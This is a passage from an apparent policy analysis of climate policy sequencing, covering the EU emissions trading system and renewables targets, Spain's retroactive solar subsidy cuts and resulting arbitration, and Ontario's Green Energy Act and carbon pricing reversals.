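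By then the ETS also had its own constituency. Permit sales paid for credits on household electricity bills and for public transport and housing, and the 2025 package promised $1 billion a year to the state's high-speed railway. The recipients of this money benefit from a carbon price whether or not they have any connection with clean technology. Meanwhile, the legislature had become more worried about petrol prices. Valero had announced plans to close its refinery in Benicia, near San Francisco, and the same package made it easier to drill new oil wells in Kern County.

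## The European Union's renewables targets and its tighter carbon market

The European Union set its first renewable electricity target in 2001, passed the law creating its Emissions Trading System (ETS) in 2003, and then tightened the ETS three times. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner therefore counted the EU as a place where sequencing had worked politically. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020), the most detailed study of the European case, supports only part of this. It found that cheaper renewables made a stricter carbon market easier to accept, but that the renewables industry saw that market as a rival for years.

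### Two policies side by side

The renewables directives set targets and leave each country to choose its own subsidies or quotas. The ETS applies directly to power stations, factories and some airlines and ships.

| Law passed | Renewables target | ETS |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | 22% of electricity by 2010, not binding | National caps, nearly all permits free |
| 2009 | 20% of all energy by 2020, with binding national targets | One EU cap, falling by 1.74% a year from 2013; auctions for power companies |
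| 2018 | 32% of all energy by 2030, binding only on the EU as a whole | Cap falls by 2.2% a year from 2021 |
| 2023 | 42.5% of all energy by 2030, binding only on the EU as a whole | Cap falls by 4.3% a year from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028 |

The annual cut to the ETS cap is a percentage of a fixed starting quantity, so at a given rate the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year and eventually reaches zero. When the rate was 1.74 percent, the cap fell by about 38 million tonnes a year. The 2023 reform nearly doubled the rate then in force and aimed for emissions 62 percent below their 2005 level by 2030.

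At first, each government decided how many permits its own companies would receive, subject to review by the European Commission, and many were generous. In 2006 the first emissions figures showed that companies had more permits than they needed, and the price fell from about €30 to almost nothing in 2007. The single cap ended allocation by national governments, but a surplus still built up because the financial crisis cut industrial output and companies imported cheap credits for emissions cuts abroad. By the early 2010s companies had about 2 billion surplus permits, and the price had fallen below €5.

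The EU responded by postponing the sale of 900 million permits and then creating a market stability reserve, which began operating in 2019. Under its original rules, if companies held more than 833 million unused permits, the reserve withheld a number equal to 12 percent of the surplus from the next auctions. It released permits if the surplus fell below 400 million. The 2018 reform doubled the rate to 24 percent until 2023 and limited how many permits the reserve could hold. The EU would cancel any permits above that limit. The 2023 reform kept the higher rate. By the end of 2024 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion permits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*.

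Permit prices rose to between €20 and €30 after the 2018 reform. They passed €80 in 2021, ten times their 2017 level, as Dwyer (2026) reports in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the carbon market. Prices rose partly because gas was expensive, so power companies burned more coal and needed more permits. The price briefly reached €100 in early 2023. Permit auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, according to Silva's *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* (2026).

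It is less clear that the renewables directives became stricter. The EU-wide target rose, but the 2018 directive dropped binding national targets, so the Commission could no longer take a country to court for missing its target. Three of the experts Leipprand and colleagues interviewed considered this a serious risk, while three others thought closer monitoring might make up for it.

### How subsidised renewables lower the carbon price

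Subsidies for renewables can weaken an existing emissions trading system. Suppose companies would emit 120 million tonnes a year without a carbon price and the cap is 100 million, so they have to cut 20 million. If the cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and each further million tonnes costs €2 a tonne more than the last, the permit price will be €40. The government then subsidises wind farms that cut coal plants' emissions by 8 million tonnes a year.

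| | Without wind farms | With subsidised wind farms | With wind farms and a lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions before carbon pricing (million tonnes) | 120 | 112 | 112 |
| Cap (million tonnes) | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Cuts still needed (million tonnes) | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Permit price | €40 | €24 | €40 |
| Actual emissions (million tonnes) | 100 | 100 | 92 |

With the same cap, the wind farms lower the permit price to €24 but do not lower emissions, because other companies use the permits that the coal plants no longer need. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Early support can thus weaken the carbon market it is meant to prepare for, because the lower price gives a steelmaker less reason to invest in cleaner equipment. If the government auctions every permit, its revenue also falls from €4 billion to €2.4 billion.

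The last column shows that if the wind farms lead legislators to lower the next cap by 8 million tonnes, the price returns to €40 and emissions fall. The sequencing argument concerns this decision about the next cap, whereas the waterbed effect describes what happens between reforms. The EU also negotiated its renewables targets and its caps together in 2009 and again for 2030, so it could account for some of the expected wind and solar power when it set the cap.

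When Leipprand and colleagues wrote, nobody had established how large the waterbed effect was in Europe. The recession and the imported credits also contributed to the surplus, so it is hard to say how much of the low price was due to renewables. Opponents of renewables subsidies still used the waterbed argument heavily. Around 2014, Britain and several other countries, backed by industry lobbies, offered to accept a strong emissions target if the EU abandoned its renewables target.

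Four of the interviewees said the low price also had a political advantage. It contradicted the most alarming forecasts of what the ETS would cost, and it showed clearly that the system needed repair. If subsidies helped to keep the price down, they may have weakened the ETS in the short run but made it easier to tighten later.

The reserve makes the cap respond partly to subsidies. In the example, suppose companies save the 8 million spare permits and the total surplus stays well above the threshold. At a rate of 24 percent, the reserve withholds about 1.9 million of them in the first year and 4.5 million over three years. If the EU cancels those permits, the wind farms do reduce total emissions, and the price falls less. The 2018 reform also let governments cancel permits themselves when they close power stations.

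However, this works only for permits that companies save while the surplus is large. Promising wind farms for the 2030s could even backfire, because companies would expect cheaper permits later. They would save fewer permits today and emit more, leaving the reserve with less to withhold.

The protection may also be temporary. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling surplus permits, and member states agreed on their own position on the reserve in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). A permit that stays in the reserve can return to the market, so a subsidy that frees a permit might only delay the pollution. The Commission also wants to lower the withholding rate to 12 percent from 2028. In the example, the reserve would then withhold only 2.5 million of the 8 million permits over three years.

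### The renewables industry and the ETS

Leipprand and colleagues used process tracing, reconstructing in detail how one decision led to another. They studied official documents and earlier research, then in 2018 interviewed 19 experts, most of them officials. Eleven were German, probably because some already knew the researchers and were more willing to reply. Only one worked in Eastern Europe, where governments resisted the ETS most, and none worked for a utility, a manufacturer or a renewable energy company.

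The interview guide may also have biased answers toward the theory. It opened with a "possible ETS story", in which a weak early system made stepwise tightening possible, followed by a question about whether the expert agreed. The researchers chose the EU partly because its rising climate targets made it a likely place to find sequencing. If the interest-group effect was weak even there, that is stronger evidence against it than a weak result elsewhere would be.

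The evidence that renewables subsidies built a coalition for carbon pricing was weak. Renewable energy associations, environmental groups and Green parties did not support the ETS when the EU introduced it. They doubted that it would do much for the climate and feared that it would give governments a reason to end renewables subsidies. Seven interviewees described a strong rivalry between the supporters of the two policies. Subsidies had created a lobby that was influential in renewables policy and helped to shape the 2009 directive, but for years it lobbied mainly for more support for renewables.

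In the late 2010s, the renewables industry began to have more to gain from a high carbon price, because subsidies were shifting from fixed tariffs towards top-ups on market income and renewable plants were starting to compete without any support. A high carbon price also makes each top-up cheaper for the government, which protects the subsidy from complaints about its cost. Coalitions of environmental groups and businesses helped to find a compromise on the 2018 ETS reform, and German renewables companies were publicly calling for carbon pricing by then. The two-way contracts for difference that Germany now plans could reduce the industry's interest in a high carbon price again, because producers would not keep the extra income it brings.

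Cheap wind and solar power made it less costly to require emissions cuts from the power sector, where most of the early reductions took place. Leipprand and colleagues concluded that falling costs, together with what officials learned from conflicts between the renewables targets and the carbon market, explained the growing importance of carbon pricing better than an alliance with the renewables industry did.

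Subsidies could also create opposition. Seven interviewees said that costly solar booms, first in Spain and then in the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria, had made governments less willing to accept stricter European renewables targets. The EU had no way to compensate a country for such a shock.

### Other reasons for the tightening

Much of what made the ETS stricter was policy feedback from the early ETS itself and had little to do with renewables. Under national caps, every government had a reason to give its own companies plenty of permits. Officials found the resulting negotiations tedious and frustrating, and seven interviewees said governments did not resist when the Commission proposed a single cap. One remarked that "no-one wanted to continue with national allocation." Centralisation made it less useful for companies to lobby their own governments, and a change of government in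 one country could no longer loosen that country's cap.

The renewables directives never went through the same change. The Commission twice proposed a common European market in renewable energy certificates, and governments refused both times. Countries with successful feed-in tariffs were among those that resisted, to protect their own industries. In this case, the constituency that early support had created obstructed a more uniform policy, although it is debatable whether that policy would have been better.

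Treaty commitments are another explanation. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the EU promised to cut emissions by 8 percent, and later adopted targets of 20 percent by 2020 and 40 percent by 2030, since raised to 55 percent. Officials calculate the ETS cap almost directly from such targets. Loosening the cap would require deeper cuts from cars, homes and farms, so two interviewees thought the ETS had a built-in tendency to tighten. But Kyoto explains the first cap better than the later ones, since the EU chose its later targets largely for itself. It may have been more willing to do so because renewables were getting cheaper.

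Targets also cannot explain the reserve. Emissions were already below the cap in the 2010s, so the EU did not need to withdraw permits to meet its 2020 target. Officials worried that the low permit price would not encourage the investments needed for later cuts. Six interviewees cited this concern as a main motive for the reforms, so learning from the surplus is the best-supported explanation for the reserve.

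Compensation explains why opponents did not block these reforms. Poorer countries in Central and Eastern Europe, many dependent on coal, obtained several concessions in 2009. They later formed a blocking minority against the reserve, but this group broke up when the other countries agreed to let the poorer countries contribute fewer permits to the reserve. Manufacturers received free permits and focused much of their lobbying on getting more. One interviewee said that "all they would ask for in meetings was higher shares of free allocation." According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), companies have received about €255 billion worth of free permits since 2013, nearly as much as the €270 billion that the ETS has raised. Leipprand and colleagues point out that compensation reduced resistance but did not create new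 demand for stricter rules.

Utilities were the strongest candidates for an industrial constituency. They could pass on the carbon price to their customers more easily than steelmakers, which compete with foreign producers. In the early years, many charged customers for the value of permits they had received for free. Like PG&E in California, utilities with plenty of nuclear, hydroelectric or wind power also stood to gain. Three interviewees thought that some power companies were pushing harder for ambitious reform, and Leipprand and colleagues attribute the change to both renewables policies and the ETS. The interest-group effect therefore seems to have worked mostly through old companies that had entered a new business, rather than through the new industries at the centre of the original theory. Without interviews at the companies, it is hard to tell how much influence they had.

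Governments also acquired an interest in the ETS because they receive most of the auction revenue. Five interviewees thought this was turning finance ministers into supporters, but six others thought the sums were too small to matter much. Annual revenue has grown well beyond its 2018 level, so the five may have a better case now.

### The 2040 target and the 2026 review

In 2026 the ETS faced its most serious challenge in years. The EU's climate law now requires emissions in 2040 to be 90 percent below their 1990 level. Foreign carbon credits can supply up to 5 of those 90 percentage points. If the cap kept falling at its current rate, it would reach zero around 2039, which the Commission considers faster than the target requires.

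In March, ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the ETS an "existential risk" to important industries. Italy had earlier asked the EU to suspend it. In June, four of Europe's largest steel and chemical manufacturers demanded an immediate halt to the system (Makuch, 2026, *Steel and chemicals giants demand freeze to EU's flagship climate policy*). Airlines urged the Commission not to extend it to more international flights. The Netherlands, Denmark, Spain, Finland, Portugal, Luxembourg and Sweden instead asked the Commission to strengthen the ETS (Makuch, 2026, *Spain, Netherlands, 5 other countries issue plea to protect ETS*).

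The Commission's proposal of 17 July would slow the annual fall in the cap to 3.7 percent between 2031 and 2035 and 1.7 percent between 2036 and 2040. Some free permits that were to end by 2034 would continue until 2038 if companies invest in cleaner production in Europe. The Commission also proposed a €100 billion fund for industrial decarbonisation. The environmental group WWF estimates that the changes would allow 2 billion tonnes of extra emissions, while a Green member of the European Parliament put the figure at 1.4 billion. Earlier compensation had secured acceptance of a tighter cap, but this proposal would give manufacturers more compensation and a looser cap.

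WindEurope, the wind industry's association, criticised the proposal for slowing decarbonisation. In October Eurelectric, the electricity industry's federation, published *In support of a predictable and meaningful Emissions Trading System* (2026), a letter in which business and investor associations asked EU leaders to preserve the cap's trajectory and direct at least half of the revenue to the sectors that the ETS covers. They were therefore defending a source of money as well as the cap. Clean Energy Wire's *German NGO alliance urges government to resist proposals to weaken EU emissions trading* (2026) reports that eight German environmental groups called the ETS a success story in an open letter. Renewables companies and environmentalists were now defending a policy that both had distrusted two decades earlier.

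Even the steel industry was divided. At a conference in Brussels in November, some steelmakers said they had invested heavily because they trusted the carbon price, according to Silva's *Steelmakers call for predictable ETS* (2026). These companies would lose part of their advantage if the EU made pollution cheaper for their competitors. Sequencing predicts this kind of interest, but in this case regulation helped to create it.

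The EU has had more trouble extending carbon pricing to households. The 2023 reform created a second ETS for heating and road fuels, due to start in 2027 but later postponed to 2028. In June 2026, governments and the European Parliament agreed to release 40 million extra permits if the price passes €45 a tonne, twice as many as previously planned. In July, ten countries, again including Italy and Poland, asked the Commission to reconsider the second system as well, without success. Decades of support for renewable electricity had done much less to lower the price of alternatives to gas boilers and petrol cars, and voters in every country will pay more for fuel.

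A leaked November compromise on the main ETS contained further concessions to industry on free permits and foreign credits, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). The following week, eight countries jointly defended the carbon market against calls for delay (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026). The reform survived a key vote in early December, but lawmakers were still fighting over how quickly industry should have to pay, according to Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026).

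## Spain's retroactive cuts to solar payments

Spain's solar boom was the first of several that made European governments wary of stricter renewables targets. It began with a 2007 decree that guaranteed owners of small solar plants 44 cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, and a lower rate for the rest of the plant's life. From 2010, Spanish governments reduced these payments for plants already built.

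### The rush before September 2008

The decree set a target of 371 megawatts of solar capacity. Once Spain reached 85 percent of it, developers would have another 12 months to connect plants at the existing rate. Spain reached that level in September 2007, so the deadline was the end of September 2008. SolarPlaza's *Exploding Spanish PV Market Interesting For International Investors* (2007) pointed out that nothing limited how much capacity could qualify in the meantime. Developers needed only six to twelve months to build a plant, so even those who had not yet started could meet the deadline.

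Spain had 544 megawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2007 and 3,116 megawatts when the next decree took effect, more than eight times the target. *A Cautionary Tale* (del Río and Mir-Artigues, 2014) traces the boom to several causes besides the deadline. Officials had aimed for a return of about 7 percent, but the best sites earned 10 to 15 percent because panel prices were falling and the tariff was not reduced to match. The 2007 decree had also raised the rate for medium-sized plants by 82 percent. Developers divided large solar farms into many small plants to collect the higher rates. Investors were leaving a stagnating housing market, and some banks lent the full cost of a project.

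Regional governments issued the permits and wanted the jobs, while electricity customers across Spain shared the cost. The central government apparently did not know how much solar capacity was coming until about April 2008. Two of the experts del Río and Mir-Artigues interviewed thought the market had overheated even before the deadline was set.

Annual solar subsidies rose from €194 million in 2007 to €2.6 billion in 2009. That year, solar power received 56 percent of Spain's renewable electricity subsidies and supplied 2.5 percent of its electricity. The September 2008 decree cut the tariff for new plants by around 30 percent and set quotas. The solar association ASIF had accepted that a cap was necessary but wanted it above 1,200 megawatts, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Spain's solar industry association to accept cap and lower feed-in tariff*.

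### The tariff deficit

Germany's surcharge appeared on customers' bills, but in Spain much of the tariff's cost became debt. Governments had controlled electricity prices since 1997, and the average price in 2011 was about the same as in 1996 after inflation. When bills did not cover the electricity system's costs, the utilities financed the shortfall, known as the tariff deficit, and future customers had to repay them with interest. The accumulated debt had passed €29 billion by the end of 2012, about 3 percent of Spain's GDP.

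Renewable subsidies were only one source of the electricity system's annual shortfall. The shortfall was already above €3 billion in 2005, when solar subsidies cost €14 million and all renewable subsidies about €800 million. Expensive gas, power networks, support for Spanish coal and the high cost of supplying the islands also added to the system's costs.

Figures in *A Cautionary Tale* imply that renewable subsidies totaled about €27 billion between 2004 and 2012, including €11.5 billion for solar. These sums equal roughly 90 and 40 percent of the debt, but they overstate the share that renewables caused, because customers' bills paid for part of every cost. The debt can't be divided exactly among its causes, since any cost could be counted as the one the bills didn't cover. But renewable subsidies grew very quickly, to more than €5 billion in 2012, and solar accounted for over half of the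 increase after 2007.

### Five cuts in four years

| Date | Change for existing solar plants |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | Payments stop after 25 years (soon extended to 28) |
| December 2010 | The tariff covers only a limited number of hours a year |
| December 2012 | A new 7 percent tax applies to revenue from all electricity generation |
| February 2013 | Tariffs rise with an inflation index that excludes energy and food, and so usually rise more slowly |
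| July 2013 to June 2014 | A "reasonable return" replaces the tariff |

In January 2012 the government also stopped all support for new renewable plants.

The cap on hours limited how much electricity each plant could sell at the tariff. For fixed panels built under the 2007 decree, the limit was 1,250 hours at full capacity, and the owner had to sell any further output at the market price.

The last reform abolished the guaranteed price. Instead, the government estimated what a standard plant of each type had cost and topped up market income so that such a plant would earn about 7.4 percent a year before tax over its standard life, which was 30 years for solar. This rate was the yield on Spanish government bonds plus three percentage points. Past income counted towards the return, so a plant that had earned more than 7.4 percent in its early years received less later.

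An invented example shows what this meant for an owner. A 100-kilowatt plant with fixed panels cost €500,000. The owner borrowed the full amount over 15 years at 5 percent and repays €48,200 a year. Running costs are €6,000 a year. The plant produces 150,000 kilowatt-hours a year, equal to 1,500 hours at full capacity, and the market price is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The example ignores inflation.

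| Rules | Annual income | Left after running costs and loan |
|---|---|---|
| Promised in 2007 | €66,000 | €11,800 |
| With the cap on hours | €56,300 | €2,100 |
| With the cap and the 7 percent tax | €52,300 | −€1,900 |
| "Reasonable return" from 2014 | €41,800 | −€12,400 |

The last row assumes that the government's standard cost is also €500,000. After allowing for a 7.4 percent return, five years of income leave about €402,000 to be recovered. Recovering this over the next 25 years requires €35,800 a year plus running costs.

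Under the payments originally promised, the owner would have earned about 11 percent a year. The government could fairly say that 7.4 percent was close to what officials had intended in 2007. But it spread that return over 30 years, while the bank wanted its money back in 15, so an owner could be due a reasonable return and still be unable to repay the loan on schedule. Owners whose plants had cost more than the official standard did worse.

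### Why the owners could not stop the cuts

Spain's solar industry employed 41,700 people in 2008, but 26,300 of those jobs were temporary. Total employment had fallen to 13,900 by 2009, before the first retroactive cut. Spain also lacked an industrial ally as strong as Germany's machinery makers. It imported €5.2 billion of solar equipment in 2008, over half of it from China, and exported only €250 million.

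Many of the remaining owners were small investors, and they were poorly organised. From 2007 the industry had more than one association, and some of the people del Río and Mir-Artigues interviewed thought this weakened its lobbying. The associations persuaded the Senate to oppose the cap on hours, but the lower house approved it in January 2011. Because the government had used a special type of decree, only political parties in parliament could challenge the cap in the Constitutional Court.

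The utilities were better organised and had reasons to want lower solar payments. They had financed the tariff deficit, and Spain had far more generating capacity than it needed, with about 93,000 megawatts in 2009 against a peak demand of 44,000. Every solar plant took sales from their gas and coal plants. These reasons do not show that the utilities' lobbying was decisive.

The debt crisis probably mattered more. From 2010 the Spanish government was struggling to convince lenders that it could control its finances, and it was also taking responsibility for selling the electricity debt to international investors. A change of party does not explain the retroactive cuts, because a Socialist government made the first ones and a conservative government made the rest. The speed of solar growth alone does not explain them either, since Germany built more solar capacity between 2010 and 2012 than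 Spain had in its boom, without reducing payments to existing plants.

Hiding the cost in a debt protected the tariff from angry customers at first, but it also meant that their complaints could not warn the government early about rising costs. Del Río and Mir-Artigues found no clear evidence of what the public thought of the boom or the cuts. Politicians and officials were the ones worried about the cost, and they could reduce it without fearing that the public would side with solar owners.

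The committed-capital effect also made the owners vulnerable to payment cuts. Because they would keep selling electricity even after a large cut, the government could save money without losing the supply. The plants kept operating, as in Behmer's model, but their owners lost much of the income they had been promised.

In 2010, before the cuts became law, rumours of retroactive changes froze new investment, according to IISD's *Fiscal deficit forces Spain to slash renewable energy subsidies*. Del Río and Mir-Artigues add that lenders became more cautious, which raised the cost of borrowing for later projects. A government that breaks a promise to investors may have to offer them more the next time, which makes early subsidies a less dependable way to prepare for later policy.

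### Foreign investors and the treaty

Foreign investors had a realistic chance of compensation for the cuts, while Spanish owners of identical plants did not. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments across borders, let foreign investors take Spain to international arbitration. Spanish owners had to use Spanish courts, which dismissed nearly all of their claims in full, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*.

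*2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026) reports that investors brought at least 52 treaty claims and that Spain lost 27 of them. Investors who won awards were not necessarily paid. The EU's highest court has ruled that the treaty's arbitration clause does not apply to disputes between an EU investor and an EU country. In March 2025 the European Commission also decided that one award of €101 million was illegal state aid, so Spain could not pay it. Spain made its first payment, about €32 million, that June, in a case where the Commission's objection did not apply because the original investor was Japanese.

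Creditors have therefore tried to collect outside the EU. An Australian court upheld four awards worth €470 million in August 2025. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal against a ruling that let American courts consider such claims, though creditors still have to find Spanish assets they can legally seize (Troutman, *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards*, 2026). By October, American courts had ruled against Spain 13 times (El Español, *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España*, 2026).

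Elsewhere that month, according to Economía Digital, Spain lost a case in Singapore over a €291 million award to the American company NextEra (*España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones*, 2026), but won one in Belgium and recovered €75.7 million (*España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables*, 2026).

Spain's main legal defence may now be weakening. On 19 November 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the EU's highest court, argued in a non-binding opinion on a Romanian case that compensating an investor for harm the state has caused is different from granting a subsidy. *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026) puts Spain's unpaid bill at €2.37 billion, including interest and legal costs.

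Even if Spain paid the arbitration awards in full, this would do little to rebuild a constituency for solar power. Some of the original investors have sold their awards to Blasket, a company that specialises in collecting them and has no obvious interest in Spain's climate policy.

### Solar power returns

In 2013 Spain had 4.7 gigawatts of solar capacity, according to Deloitte, and offered almost no support for adding more. Del Río and Mir-Artigues expected a bleak future for the industry but thought large plants might survive on market income alone. In April 2025, Spanish solar plants set a record by producing more than 20 gigawatts at once. Solar supplied 22 percent of the country's electricity that year (Aris 2026, *Spain cuts the link between gas and power*).

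The constituency of 2008 probably had little to do with this. Most of its workers had lost their jobs, several manufacturers had closed or been sold, and the small owners were still fighting over their old payments. New plants could compete because panels had become cheap. Companies that earn their money from the market also rely less on a government's promise of future payments, which may be why the cuts did not keep them away. The experience of Spanish firms that had survived by working abroad may have helped, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

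Spain's boom contributed to the fall in costs. Chinese factories, which were expanding fast, supplied about 1,700 megawatts of the panels Spain installed in 2008. Spanish customers helped pay for an industry whose cheaper panels they could later import. The cuts mostly ended the interest-group effect of sequencing but left the cost effect in place.

Cheap solar power has since given households a reason to favour it. Ember's *Renewables shield Spanish consumers from elevated gas prices* (2026) estimates that a typical household on the regulated tariff would pay €10 more a month if gas still influenced electricity prices as strongly as in 2021.

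The episode may have delayed stricter climate law. Spain passed its first general climate law, with a target of climate neutrality by 2050, only in 2021. The International Energy Agency observes in a review that ending the tariff deficit and closing the coal mines had allowed Spain to give priority to the energy transition, which suggests that the deficit had been an obstacle. But the annual shortfall ended in 2014, and the conservative government of the time passed no such law before losing power in 2018. The change of government therefore explains the timing at least as well. Spanish power stations and factories were subject to the EU's carbon market throughout, so the cuts did not exempt them from carbon pricing.

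## Electricity bills and the backlash in Ontario and Australia

In Ontario, Canada's most populous province, and in Australia, customers paid for renewable energy mostly through their electricity bills, whereas Spain deferred much of the cost of its solar boom as debt. Opposition parties in both places won elections after promising to lower bills. The new governments then abolished carbon prices within about two years of their introduction. Ontario also repealed most of its support for renewable energy, while Australia kept much of its support.

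### Ontario's Green Energy Act

Ontario's Liberal Party took office in 2003 promising to close the province's coal plants. In 2006 it introduced a modest feed-in tariff, which attracted more projects in just over a year than officials had expected in ten. The Green Energy and Green Economy Act of May 2009 led to a more generous version with 20-year contracts. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Electricity Sector* (2011) estimates that the higher wind and solar rates added C$4.4 billion to the cost of those contracts.

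Small solar plants received 80.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, whether on a roof or on the ground. Ground-mounted panels were cheaper to install, so their owners could earn 23 or 24 percent a year instead of the intended 11. The province's power agency recommended a lower rate in February 2010, but the government did not announce one until July. More than 11,000 applications arrived in the meantime, and the government gave them all the old rate to reassure investors. The auditor put the cost of the delay at about C$950 million over 20 years.

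The Act was also meant to revive manufacturing. To get the tariff, developers had to buy a minimum share of their equipment and services in Ontario, at first 25 percent for wind farms and 50 percent for large solar plants. A Korean consortium led by Samsung promised to build factories in return for 2,500 megawatts of contracts and an extra payment. Japan and the European Union challenged the local-content rule at the World Trade Organization. It ruled against Ontario in 2013, and the province dropped the rule. The government had expected about 40,000 renewable energy jobs, but 30,000 of these were construction jobs that would last one to three years.

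The Act also took away municipalities' power to refuse wind and solar projects. Dalton McGuinty, the premier at the time, later said local control would have kept the industry out of Ontario, because each mayor would have sent developers to the next town. More than 50 groups organised against wind farms, and 78 municipalities passed resolutions opposing wind farms, but the resolutions had no legal effect.

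### Votes near the turbines

Communities could neither invite nor refuse a wind farm, so their political views had little influence on where developers built. This gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the votes lost over wind farms. *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015), a thesis that became a journal article in 2016, compared 6,186 voting precincts in the 26 districts where developers had proposed or built wind farms.

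One method followed each precinct through the elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. The Liberal share of the vote fell by 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposed turbine than in those without, and by 8 to 10 points more where a turbine was already running. The other method used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines, then compared 354 precincts within 3 kilometres of a proposal with 354 similar ones elsewhere. It found that the Liberals lost almost 8 points within 3 kilometres of a proposal, with no effect farther away.

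The wind method would mislead if windy places were turning against the Liberals for some other reason. Many of these places are near the Great Lakes, so Stokes controlled for distance to the lakes. She also confirmed that wind strength did not predict the Liberal vote in 2003, before the turbines came. The federal Liberals, who had no say over the policy, lost only 1 or 2 points near turbines, which suggests that most of the voters who changed sides knew the province was responsible.

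The turbines cost the Liberals about 6,050 votes in 2011. The party fell one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed the wind farms. Stokes notes, however, that the turbines may not have changed the result in any district. The study also leaves out the cities, where the policy may have won votes. In a 2010 poll, 90 percent of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region. The government nevertheless froze new wind development after the election, and in 2014 the Liberals won back their majority.

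People living near Ontario's wind farms objected to the noise and appearance of the turbines, to their feared effects on health and house prices, and to having no say. A share of the revenue might have satisfied them, but cheaper turbines would not have. Anger about electricity bills spread across the province, including places where nobody could see a turbine.

### What renewables added to Ontario's bills

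Ontario's electricity prices rose 71 percent between 2008 and 2016, compared with 34 percent across Canada, according to the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank. Renewable energy contributed little to the early part of this rise. Bills rose 26 percent between 2008 and 2010, which the auditor attributed mainly to capital investment, power plant refurbishment and a new sales tax. *A Historical and Comparative Perspective on Ontario's Electricity Rates* explains that Ontario was also catching up after years of frozen rates and the loss of a fifth of its generating capacity in the late 1990s.

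Renewables added more to bills after 2010. When the Act passed, the energy ministry said the Act would add about 1 percent a year to bills. Eighteen months later, the ministry forecast that bills would rise by 7.9 percent a year for five years, and attributed 56 percent of the increase to renewable energy and the power lines it needed. At that rate, bills would have risen by about 46 percent over the five years, including 26 percentage points from renewables and their power lines.

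Later accounts identify nuclear power as the largest contributor to Ontario's rising electricity costs. The Environmental Commissioner of Ontario's *Making Connections* (2018) reports that the annual cost of the electricity system rose from C$15.5 billion in 2006 to C$21.3 billion in 2016, after inflation, with wind and solar contributing the most after nuclear. The commissioner's summary of the report (Saxe 2018) shows that wind and solar each accounted for 12 percent of generation costs in 2016 but supplied 7 percent and 2 percent of the electricity, respectively. Together they cost about C$3.4 billion, or 16 percent of the system's total cost. Most of this cost was added after 2006, but it can't simply be counted as part of the C$5.8 billion increase, because wind and solar also helped replace coal plants, which had their own running costs.

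Households could not see the cost of the contracts on their bills because it was part of the general electricity charge. In a 2010 survey that the auditor cites, only 14 percent of respondents thought renewable energy would raise prices. Opposition parties and the auditor's report linked the cost to the government for voters, who by Douglas Arnold's reasoning should not have punished it otherwise. The government's low early estimate also made its later forecast look worse.

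In 2017 Ontario's Liberal government cut household electricity bills by an average of 25 percent, largely by borrowing. The average bill was then 13 percent lower than in 2006 after inflation, but future customers would have to repay the loans with interest. The late discount did little to help the Liberals, who fell to seven seats in the 2018 election. Voters had other complaints after 15 years of Liberal government, so the result does not measure their anger about electricity.

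### Repeal in Ontario and the end of Canada's consumer charge

Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives won that election, cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts for early-stage projects and repealed the Green Energy Act. The repeal restored municipal planning powers and prevented developers from appealing when a municipality refused to rezone land for them, according to the Environmental Registry of Ontario's *Repeal of the Green Energy Act*. The energy minister, Greg Rickford, cited rising bills and the loss of local control (Biz X Magazine's *Ontario Scraps the Green Energy Act*).

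The repeal strengthened local control much more than it lowered bills, because plants already running kept their 20-year contracts. This committed-capital effect preserved the cost as well as the clean electricity. From 2021, Ford's government moved most of the extra cost of these contracts to the provincial budget, as Germany did with its surcharge a year later.

Ford also cancelled Ontario's cap-and-trade system, which had started only in January 2017. The new government's plan had weaker emissions targets and no carbon price for most emitters (Environmental Commissioner of Ontario, *A Healthy, Happy, Prosperous Ontario*, 2019). Quebec and British Columbia, by contrast, had introduced carbon prices without a significant backlash (Bourgeois 2020).

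Ontario followed the recommended sequence, subsidising clean energy for a decade and then pricing carbon, but it lost both policies. Hoffmann (2020), in *Self reinforcing and self undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation*, lists Ontario's tariff among policies that paid clean-technology companies directly without creating a strong coalition. The short-lived construction jobs and the failed local-content rule probably contributed to this. Ownership was also narrow. Ontario had about 28,000 solar projects in 2018 and more than five million households, so the tariff was only a cost for almost everybody.

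The cancellation brought Ontario under a different carbon price. From April 2019 the federal government charged for carbon in fuels in provinces without an adequate system of their own, and returned most of the money to households. By 2024 a family of four in Ontario was receiving C$1,120 a year. The charge on petrol had reached 17.61 cents a litre, according to Narcity's *Everything you need to know about gas prices & rebates*, or about C$8.80 for a 50-litre tank. Drivers saw the price of petrol every time they filled up, while the rebate arrived in their bank accounts four times a year, regardless of what they had bought.

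The federal Conservatives promised to "axe the tax", meaning the consumer carbon charge. On 14 March 2025, the day Mark Carney became prime minister, his Liberal government announced that it would set the charge to zero from 1 April. The rebate would also end, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025). Carbon pricing for industry continued. The rebate had given millions of households a financial reason to defend the charge, but no company or association depended on it, and the Liberals removed the charge just before an election after defending it for years.

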